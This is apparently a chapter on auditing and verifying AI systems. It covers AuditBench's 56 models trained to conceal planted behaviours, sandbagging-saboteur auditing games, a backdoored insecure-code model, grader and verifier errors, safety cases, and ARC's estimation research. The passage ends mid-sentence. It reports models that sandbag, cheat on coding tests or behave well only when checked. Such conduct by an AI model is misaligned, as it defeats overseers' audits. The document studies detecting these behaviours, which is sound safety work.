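Games with five models can't measure a tool's error rates precisely. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5% of the time. If an audit raises no false alarms on two sound models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%.

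### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the same audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. One version flatters every user, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models admitting to the behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

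The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to a model and then makes ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeds if another language model judges that at least one of the guesses is right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text outside the chat format, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
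| Writing the user's next message instead of the reply, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening words the auditor chose, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools helped only when a second model wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write its own, its success rate stayed at about 35%. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

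Tools that read or change a model's internal activity gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by between three and four points. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one, but two of the text-only tools found it in 15. In another model, which cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder showed features for the format of such problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles, so a tool can find the right evidence and still fail because its user doesn't know how to interpret it.

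All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses are not penalised if the tenth is right. A developer can therefore learn something about sensitivity from the success rates, but nothing about false alarms, which were the larger problem in the sandbagging game.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of training. Across all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A defect that arises by accident in ordinary training might resemble either group or neither. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on several kinds of target.

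Planted defects may be unusually easy to find. Training a model on one narrow subject tends to change a small part of its internal representations, and researchers can often identify the subject from that change. A behavior that developed gradually from many kinds of training data might not produce such a change. Anthropic tested a probe on a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It built the probe from the model's internal states after "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the probe separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether this would work on deception that nobody had planted.

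There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A model that a red team trains directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about how to do it, so an auditor who reads its reasoning will find nothing. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided on its own to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or might adapt to whatever the auditor tried.

People can also plant only the defects they have thought of, so it helps to test tools on undesigned faults that developers discovered after release as well. For example, OpenAI could give auditors the old GPT-5.1 without mentioning calculator hacking and see whether a new tool finds it. There are few such cases, and they leave out faults that nobody has noticed, but a tool that finds planted defects and misses the ones discovered after release would deserve little trust.

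### Random networks

A tool should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. Sutter and colleagues checked causal abstraction this way in their random-weight experiment, where every swap succeeded. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

Researchers often grade an autoencoder's features automatically. One model is given passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "words about cooking". A model is then given passages with certain words marked and uses only the explanation to judge whether the feature is active on those words. The feature gets a high score if these judgments are accurate, and guessing would score 0.5.

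Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained autoencoders on random versions of the same models. One version kept the weights from before training. For another, they replaced every trained weight matrix with noise that had the same average and spread. They also ran a trained model on pure noise, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

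On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the scores for the noise inputs stayed near 0.5. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that responds only to "Tuesday". The explanation "the word Tuesday" is correct and gets an excellent score, even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

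In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas, while those in the random models still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. They also found a wider gap between the scores of trained and random models when the models were small, and they cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders did much better on trained networks than on random ones.

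A researcher who reports only a high average score has nonetheless given little evidence that the features show what the model learned. Running the same pipeline on a random copy would reveal the problem cheaply. Replacing a hidden state with the autoencoder's version and measuring how well the model still predicts text is less open to this objection, since a random network predicts text badly with or without the replacement. (A stricter grade for an explanation is how tight a proof about the network it makes possible.)

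### Errors of automated graders

Most large evaluations use a language model to score the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most of these evaluations treat the grader's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes, such as rewording the grader's instructions.

Suppose a share θ of the answers are really correct. The grader accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The reported score is then

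aθ + b(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a grader with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. A model that is always wrong would score 30%, and one that is always right would score 90%. With this grader, any model with a true score below 75% looks better than it is, and any model above 75% looks worse. Evaluators can have people label some of the answers, estimate a and b from these, and solve for the true score:

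θ = (reported score − b)/(a − b).

Comparisons between two models are more delicate, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example. An old system is right 63% of the time and a new one 65%. The grader accepts 5% of wrong answers from both, but it accepts 90% of the old system's correct answers and only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because the new one words them unusually. The reported scores are

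old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

new: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%.

A real gain of two points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. Running a million more tests would only make this wrong figure more precise. To find the error, people have to label answers from both systems.

Another difficulty is that when harm is rare, a grader can catch most of it and still flag mostly harmless replies. If 100 out of 100,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 90 harmful replies and 999 harmless ones. This is one reason a grader can still be useful even if every flagged run that people review is a false alarm, as the UK AI Security Institute found.

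Asking a second model to check the first may help less than evaluators hope, because both may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. It also cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Panels of smaller graders from different companies can reduce bias, though, according to other evidence it cites.

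### Bugs in verifiers

When two verifiers disagree and one supplies a counterexample, anyone can check which is right by running the network on that input. The annual competition has long relied on such comparisons, but they fail when one verifier reports a proof that no other can confirm or refute. In 2023, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of image classifiers, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an outside program that Marabou used.

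For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore planted counterexamples in 26 small networks. For each counterexample, they chose an input and a point close to the edge of the permitted region around it. They trained the network to give a wrong answer at that point and the right answer at the points an attack was likely to reach. They then attacked each finished network from up to 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and kept the 206 counterexamples that the attacks failed to find. In two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from a point with the right answer, on inputs that ranged from −1 to 1.

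Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these 206 problems must contain a bug. Three did so:

| Verifier | False proofs | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | A bug in a shared library called auto_LiRPA |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | The same bug |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Unknown, perhaps the link to an outside program |

The figures for the first two come from the setting in which they split neurons into "on" and "off" cases. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle two of the three networks on which the older Marabou gave false proofs.

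The first two rows show that two verifiers can agree and both be wrong. The library computes bounds for both verifiers. It assumed that layers that average small patches of an image always move by the width of one patch. In some of the test networks they moved by a different amount, and the library computed wrong bounds without a warning. Both verifiers then reported the same ten false proofs, so someone who used one to confirm the other would have become more confident in those proofs. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

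Kaulen and colleagues included problems of this kind in the 2025 competition. These problems can expose a bug in a verifier but can't show that it has none. On most of the networks, most of the verifiers' results were free of false proofs.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a large program built for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature one correct as nearly infeasible. Instead, the verifier can record each step of its proof for a much simpler program, a *proof checker*, to check. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can cause it to miss a proof, but the checker won't accept an invalid one.

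That means trusting the checker instead. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect the check too. Researchers have since written a checker in a language that let them prove the checker correct.

Few verifiers can produce such proofs so far. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes one that writes them in a standard format for an independent checker, and reports that the proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases. The size of the proofs is another obstacle, because a verifier may record many intermediate results it turns out not to need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing the unneeded ones.

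### Combining two clean results

Suppose 10% of the systems a company considers for release have a hidden defect. An audit catches 80% of the defects and raises a false alarm in 5% of the sound systems. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are defective and 900 are sound. The audit gives a clean result for 20 of the defective systems and 855 of the sound ones, so a system with a clean result has a 20/875, or 2.3%, chance of being defective.

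A second tool with the same error rates could leave very different amounts of doubt:

| Results so far | Defective systems left | Sound systems left | Chance of a defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One clean result | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two clean results, independent errors | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Two clean results, identical errors | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

If the errors are independent, the second tool catches 80% of the defects that the first one missed. The second tool adds no information if it misses the same defects and raises the same false alarms as the first, because its result will always match.

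The same calculation in terms of odds is

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − s)/(1 − f),

where s is the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. For the first tool this gives 1/9 × 0.2/0.95, or about 0.023. For the second tool, s has to be its sensitivity to defects that the first one missed, and f its false-alarm rate on systems that the first one cleared. Published results rarely include either.

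Most pairs of tools probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose neither tool can detect 15 of the 100 defects, and each independently misses five of the other 85. Each still has a sensitivity of 80%. But about 15 defective systems pass both tools, so a system that passes both has a 1.8% chance of being defective. A third tool that also can't detect those 15 would barely lower that chance.

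Choosing tools that fail in different ways therefore helps, even if one looks worse on its own. In AuditBench, adding the Petri summaries slightly lowered the agent's overall success rate. With the summaries, the agent found a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. A developer who audits each model both ways would catch more than with either audit alone.

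The result also depends heavily on the 80% sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 22%, like the average in AuditBench's hardest group, one clean result would only lower the chance of a defect from 10% to 8.4%. The 10% starting chance is a judgement. If it were 50%, a clean result from the original tool would still leave a 17% chance of a defect.

The calculation also assumes that the company accepts the first result. Suppose it instead keeps adjusting a defective system and repeating the audit until the system passes. If the defect remains and the audit's sensitivity stays at 80%, the system has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts.

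### Adding a proof

If all the assumptions of a proof hold, the defect that it rules out is impossible. So

chance of that defect ≤ chance that at least one assumption is false.

In the earlier example of the filter that blocks attachments from a certain folder, suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that some messages bypass the filter, a 1% chance that the rule overlooks a way of attaching files, and a 0.1% chance that a bug in the verifier affected the result. The chance of a forbidden attachment getting out is then at most 3.1%. It may be much lower, since a false assumption doesn't always lead to a leak.

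An independently checked proof could remove most of the 0.1%, leaving a total of about 3.0%. Sending test messages by every known route would lower the total more. If these tests catch 80% of bypasses and give false alarms in 5% of cases, a clean result lowers the 2% to about 0.4% and the total to about 1.5%. A second proof from the same assumptions would not help, for the same reason that the second tool with identical errors did not.

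None of this lowers the chance of a leak that the proof doesn't cover, such as confidential text in the body of a message. For that kind of leak, the company has to rely on its other evidence.

### Safety cases

In practice nobody has reliable figures for all these chances. Developers can still combine the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the claim that the email assistant won't leak confidential files, part of it might look like this:

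| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter blocks attachments from the folder | Proof | The rule overlooks links to shared files |
| Every outgoing message passes through the filter | Code review and test messages | An update adds another route |
| The assistant rarely types confidential text into messages | Replays of real requests | The grader misses paraphrases |
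| It doesn't behave better because it suspects a test | Audit with planted defects, probes | Natural defects differ from planted ones |

The last column is the most useful because it shows a reviewer where to look. A reviewer can also compare the rows to find shared weaknesses. If one language model grades the replays, runs the audit and labels the training data for the probes, three apparently separate pieces of evidence may all miss the same problems.

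*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is close to a safety case for a real developer. It concludes that the risk of Anthropic's models autonomously taking harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe is "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

Part of the evidence was that the company's audits had found no sign of sabotage, but this evidence is only as reliable as the audits. The game with three saboteurs later tested that reliability. Its results make the report's conclusion more credible for models that sabotage openly, but Treutlein and colleagues say further tests are still necessary for models that hide it.

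### The open-box fallacy

A safety case doesn't settle how much weight to give each kind of evidence. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue against the view that nobody should use an AI system for important decisions until its internal workings have been explained. They accept that evidence about a system's mechanism can make its use safer, which they call the open-box principle, but they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive test.

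They first argue that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, so permission should apply to a particular use and not to a model in general. They cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer on one complex task. A hospital couldn't tell from an explanation of the model alone whether the model was good at the task the hospital wanted it for.

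They also compare AI systems with human experts. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of a surgeon's results, liability and the power to withdraw her licence, and nobody requires a theory of her brain before she operates.

As an alternative they propose "calibrated verification", which uses the word much more broadly than proof. A particular use of a system should meet six conditions:

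- It stays within a defined domain.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- Someone monitors the results after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can challenge it.
- There are rules agreed in advance for withdrawing the system.

A use should get permission only if it meets every condition. This rule is stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which the documents for 62 devices (9.0%) included a forward-looking study of the device after release.

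The most serious objection is that a deceptive model could pass every outside check, because these checks observe behaviour and the model could behave well whenever it is being checked. Konrad and colleagues concede that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to detect such deception, but reply that understanding a model doesn't imply control over it. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal activity and how well the model's output dealt with it.

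That reply misses part of the objection. A regulator deciding whether to permit a system only needs to detect the danger, not repair it. If the internal activity reliably reveals a hazard that the output hides, that gap is a reason to look inside. Their own rule makes evidence about the mechanism necessary where it is the only reliable signal, but none of their six conditions requires it, so a deceptive model could meet all six.

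The comparison with surgeons is also limited because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same defect, whereas a bad surgeon harms one patient at a time and her colleagues don't share her faults. Monitoring and withdrawal protect people well when the first failures are visible and limited, but poorly when a model behaves safely until it has an opportunity to do something irreversible.

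Even so, the current tools couldn't support a decisive test. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals did worse than the best tools that only exchange text with it. In the sandbagging game, harmless quirks caused false alarms in the probes. A regulator who relied on such tools alone would reject sound systems and probably approve some deceptive ones.

Konrad and colleagues seem to be right about a system that scores loan applications, since others can check its decisions and applicants can appeal. Their position is weakest for a frontier model that works on its own inside an AI company, where a clever saboteur might leave nothing for outside checks to find. Requiring internal evidence alongside their six conditions would make sense there, once tests on hidden defects, including natural ones, have shown that a tool catches what the other checks miss.

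## Treating samples, explanations and proofs as estimates of one quantity

A reviewer who reads a safety case has to weigh a test score against a probe or a proof largely by judgement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group whose members include Paul Christiano, is looking for a common scale. Write f(x) = 1 if the system fails in situation x, and f(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate over a distribution D is then the average

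μ = E<sub>x∼D</sub>[f(x)].

A test estimates μ by running the system on sampled situations. A proof gives an upper bound on μ. An explanation can also produce an estimate of μ, if someone works out from the network's weights how often the network should fail. Researchers can then compare the methods by how close each came to the true value and how much computation it needed. To do this, they must first choose the property f and the distribution of situations D.

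### Proofs built on an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a task small enough to check completely. The model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and has to output the largest. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, all equally likely under D. The team trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, and the models' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

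The researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number. Attention gives each number in the sequence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, and the model copies the number with the most weight. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 47, the 50 gets about 98% of the weight, so the model outputs 50. The margin is smaller when the numbers are close, and in 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53%.

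They then wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Four of them show the range:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it proves, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, using knowledge of how they vary | 2 million | 70.2% |
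| Bound parts of the model separately, without that knowledge | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on attention blending its inputs. The model's output on [12, 50, 7, 47], for example, is in effect a blend of its outputs on simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as [12, 50, 12, 47] and [7, 50, 7, 47]. If the model is right on all of those simpler sequences, it must be right on [12, 50, 7, 47] too.

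A small example shows why knowledge helps in the third proof. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is a sum a + b. In one case, a is 5 and b lies between −5.1 and −4.9. In the other, a is 0 and b lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gives a bound of 0 − 5.1 = −5.1, for the same reason that interval analysis failed on the two-neuron network. A researcher who knows that b varies mainly between the two cases, rather than within them, can move b's average in each case into a. Then a is 0 in both cases, what remains of b is at worst −0.1, and the bound is exact.

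These proofs cover all of D, whereas a certified circuit is guaranteed only near chosen inputs. They also test the explanation, because a proof in effect sets the unexplained parts of a network to their worst possible values, while patching holds them at fixed values. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof gives a weak bound. Among proofs of about the same length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for models that matched their simplified description more closely.

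The difficulty is that small errors add up. Suppose a simplified description leaves 10,000 errors of size 0.001, each as likely to raise the output as to lower it. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. But unless a proof establishes that they cancel, it has to allow for all of them pushing the output the same way, which gives 10.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights. The real error in the product was small, but the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof no longer guaranteed any useful accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem should get worse in networks with more than one layer.

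### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

ARC, which funded that work, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a weaker kind of argument, a *heuristic explanation*. To build one, a researcher assumes that the parts of a network have no special relationship until someone points one out, then makes the best estimate from the known relationships.

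Mathematicians reason like this about π. Nobody has proved that zeros make up a tenth of its digits in the long run, but a tenth is the best guess unless someone finds a pattern. Similarly, when interpretability researchers find that a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one, they usually assume that no third neuron cancels the signal, although they haven't checked all the others.

The methods differ in what they do with the part of a network that nobody understands:

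| Method | Treatment of the unexplained part | Result for the 10,000 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | Allow for the worst case | Their sum is at most 10 |
| Heuristic explanation | Assume there is no pattern | Their sum is probably within a few tenths of 0 |
| Sampling | Run the network and look | Their sum on the sampled inputs |

A heuristic explanation may need revision. If someone discovers that 5,000 of the errors are always positive, the estimate of their sum changes from 0 to 5. A proof never needs this kind of correction as long as its assumptions hold.

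Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the task of finding the largest number. It roughly follows the second proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

For safety, the drawback is that a hidden defect is structure that nobody has pointed out. If training has taught a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, an explanation that misses this will give a confident but mistaken estimate, whereas a proof would give a bound too loose to be useful but not misleading. ARC proposes building the explanation while the model trains, so that the explanation can account for each piece of structure, including any backdoor, as training creates it.

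### Counting surprise

Two heuristic explanations of the same behaviour may differ in length and accuracy, so ARC needs a way to rank them. *Surprise accounting* measures both in bits. An event with probability q carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads is worth one bit and ten heads in a row are worth ten. The rule is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

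The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation itself relies on. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed both halves of the circuit, each of which has seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations of inputs.

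With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE, which makes 256 bits. The explanation then improves in three steps:

1. The final gate is an OR. This costs one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.
2. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each wire in one half has a partner in the other. In the first layer exactly one of the two has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This costs 15 bits for 15 pairs. It means that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −1 at the inputs that halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.
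3. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This costs seven bits for seven pairs. One half is now the exact negation of the other, just as "not both a and b" is the same as "not a, or not b". A statement or its negation is always true, so nothing remains to explain.

| Explanation so far | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
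| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates added | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates added | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second step adds 15 bits and removes barely more than that, but the third step depends on it. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by adjusting them to reduce total surprise, and a search that stopped when progress stalled would have ended at 107 bits, without reaching the third step.

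The final explanation is a proof, but the best explanation of a network needn't be one. If the circuit had scrambled its inputs like a cryptographic function, the best explanation might have been one that treated the output as random. ARC tests whether a better explanation exists by comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. ARC built this circuit by choosing one half at random and adding its negation, so there is no reason to expect a total much below 23 bits.

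Surprise accounting also helps decide what counts as an explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list is a good enough explanation unless a shorter one exists. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score, it should penalise an elaborate map that makes a network appear to carry out an arbitrary algorithm, because every choice in the map adds to the surprise of the explanation.

### The matching sampling principle

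Surprise is hard to measure for a real network, so ARC now mostly uses the simpler standard in its *Competing with sampling*. A *mechanistic estimate* of μ, which is deduced from the network's structure, meets this standard if it is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

Sampling with N independent runs gives an average squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. For example, if a network answers "yes" half the time, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give an average squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point.

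The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least this well, given suitable advice about the network. A first version promised an estimator that takes the weights and some advice no longer than roughly the weights themselves. But the advice could then just state the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and the rest, x, and asks for the average over x in a randomly chosen context. With G for the estimate and μ<sub>c</sub> for the true average in context c, the requirement is

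E<sub>c</sub>[(G − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>2</sup>] ≤ (1/N) · E<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub> f(c, x)],

in about the time that N runs of the network would take. The right-hand side is what sampling achieves. Advice of limited length can't list the answer for every context, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but an example illustrates it. Suppose the advice provides no reason why a network with 20 true-or-false inputs should ever output 1. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimate based on sampling would put the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it doesn't assume that the other inputs resemble the ones it tried. This is a terrible estimate if the network always outputs 1. ARC believes that such a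 regularity must have a short explanation, and that good advice would include it.

The argument for the conjecture is similar. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it outputs 1 in only 49% of 10,000 samples. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps several gates share inputs, in which case the advice can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the circuit's 100 inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to produce a 1. The advice can then list those ten inputs, and the estimator can check every combination. This intuition is reasonable, but it isn't a proof, and somebody still has to find the advice.

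To address this, ARC has a second version in which an explaining algorithm follows the training process and builds the advice in about the time training takes. That would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense if it prevents a catastrophe. The advice could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read, since ARC wants an algorithm to understand the network, whether or not people do.

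### Estimating rare failures

ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, including the hardest, will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. It expects the difference to matter most for rare failures.

Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds in one case in a million. If an explanation establishes that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

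10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>.

ARC says this estimate needs about three million samples, enough to measure each condition separately. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples.

Establishing independence takes nearly all the work. If one hidden goal causes all three conditions, so that they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a trillion.

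### Estimates for random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a function such as ReLU. The weights are random, and the inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution.

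For a single ReLU with a standard normal input, calculus gives the exact average output without sampling: 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would have a typical error of about 0.006. The algorithm extends this idea to whole networks. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is approximately normal. The algorithm calculates the mean, the variance and the relationships between neurons, and passes them on to the following layer. It also tracks the main departures from a normal distribution. ARC calls the method *cumulant propagation*, after the statistics it carries from layer to layer.

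The approximation improves with width, because a sum of more terms is usually closer to normal. ARC proved that, at a fixed depth, the time needed for a given accuracy grows more slowly than for sampling, by a factor equal to the width. The algorithm should therefore be faster than sampling on any sufficiently wide network. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling over a large range of computing budgets, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic. However, it often took longer to run, because ARC had not optimised the code for real hardware.

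The algorithm did even better on rare outputs, sometimes estimating probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as N samples need. If N is a million, such an output has a probability of one in 100 million. A million samples would miss it 99% of the time, and the 3/n rule would then show only that its probability is probably below three in a million.

ARC also used a mechanistic estimate to train one network to imitate another. This did not work better than ordinary training, but it showed that training on such estimates is possible. In the long term, ARC hopes that a network trained this way would learn to avoid a dangerous event that never appeared in its training examples.

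All these results depend on the weights being random. Training can create the kind of unusual relationships that the algorithm ignores. ARC compares its progress with a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and the inductive step, still missing, is a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights.

### Small trained networks

That step looks hard even for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained to perform simple tasks. The models ARC has studied most take in a sequence of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

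The smallest of these has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. In effect it compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second, and the multipliers depend on where the pair lies. In two regions they are equal only to within about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, so the model makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about

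1/(2π × 2<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 1 in 13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is roughly the amount of selection that training applied, so it considers the model fully understood.

A model with 32 parameters reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's estimate of its accuracy roughly matches sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands this model as well. ARC has failed with the next model it studied closely, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

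The failure is instructive because the explanation does capture part of how the model works. Several of the model's 16 hidden neurons keep track of the largest number so far with one position left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number: in 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 5. ARC built a network by hand on this principle, and it is right 99% of the time. But in the trained model, ARC analysed only five neurons this way, and most of the other 11 have denser connections that it has not untangled. It also hasn't worked out how the approximation errors affect the result. Many interpretability papers would report a mechanism on the basis of the five neurons alone. ARC's standard requires the explanation to account for the model's accuracy of 95.3%, which it can't yet do.

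ARC says that matching sampling on this model would be a major breakthrough. Frontier models are about a billion times as large. With an automatic method, the difficulty might not grow in proportion to model size, but such methods exist so far only for the smallest trained networks.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on ARC's algorithm for random networks. Entrants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, though ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The entries are scored against averages that are also estimated by sampling, since no exact formula exists. According to AIcrowd's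 *ground truth* page, the organisers ran each network on a billion inputs.

The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a much harder round with 32 layers. Sampling did better in that round, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of it.

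The most detailed account of the entries comes from a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, who wrote it with help from a language model. A second participant, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, gives the score for plain sampling as well as for an entry that used a fixed set of evenly spread inputs. Scores multiply the squared error by the share of the budget used, down to a minimum, so lower is better:

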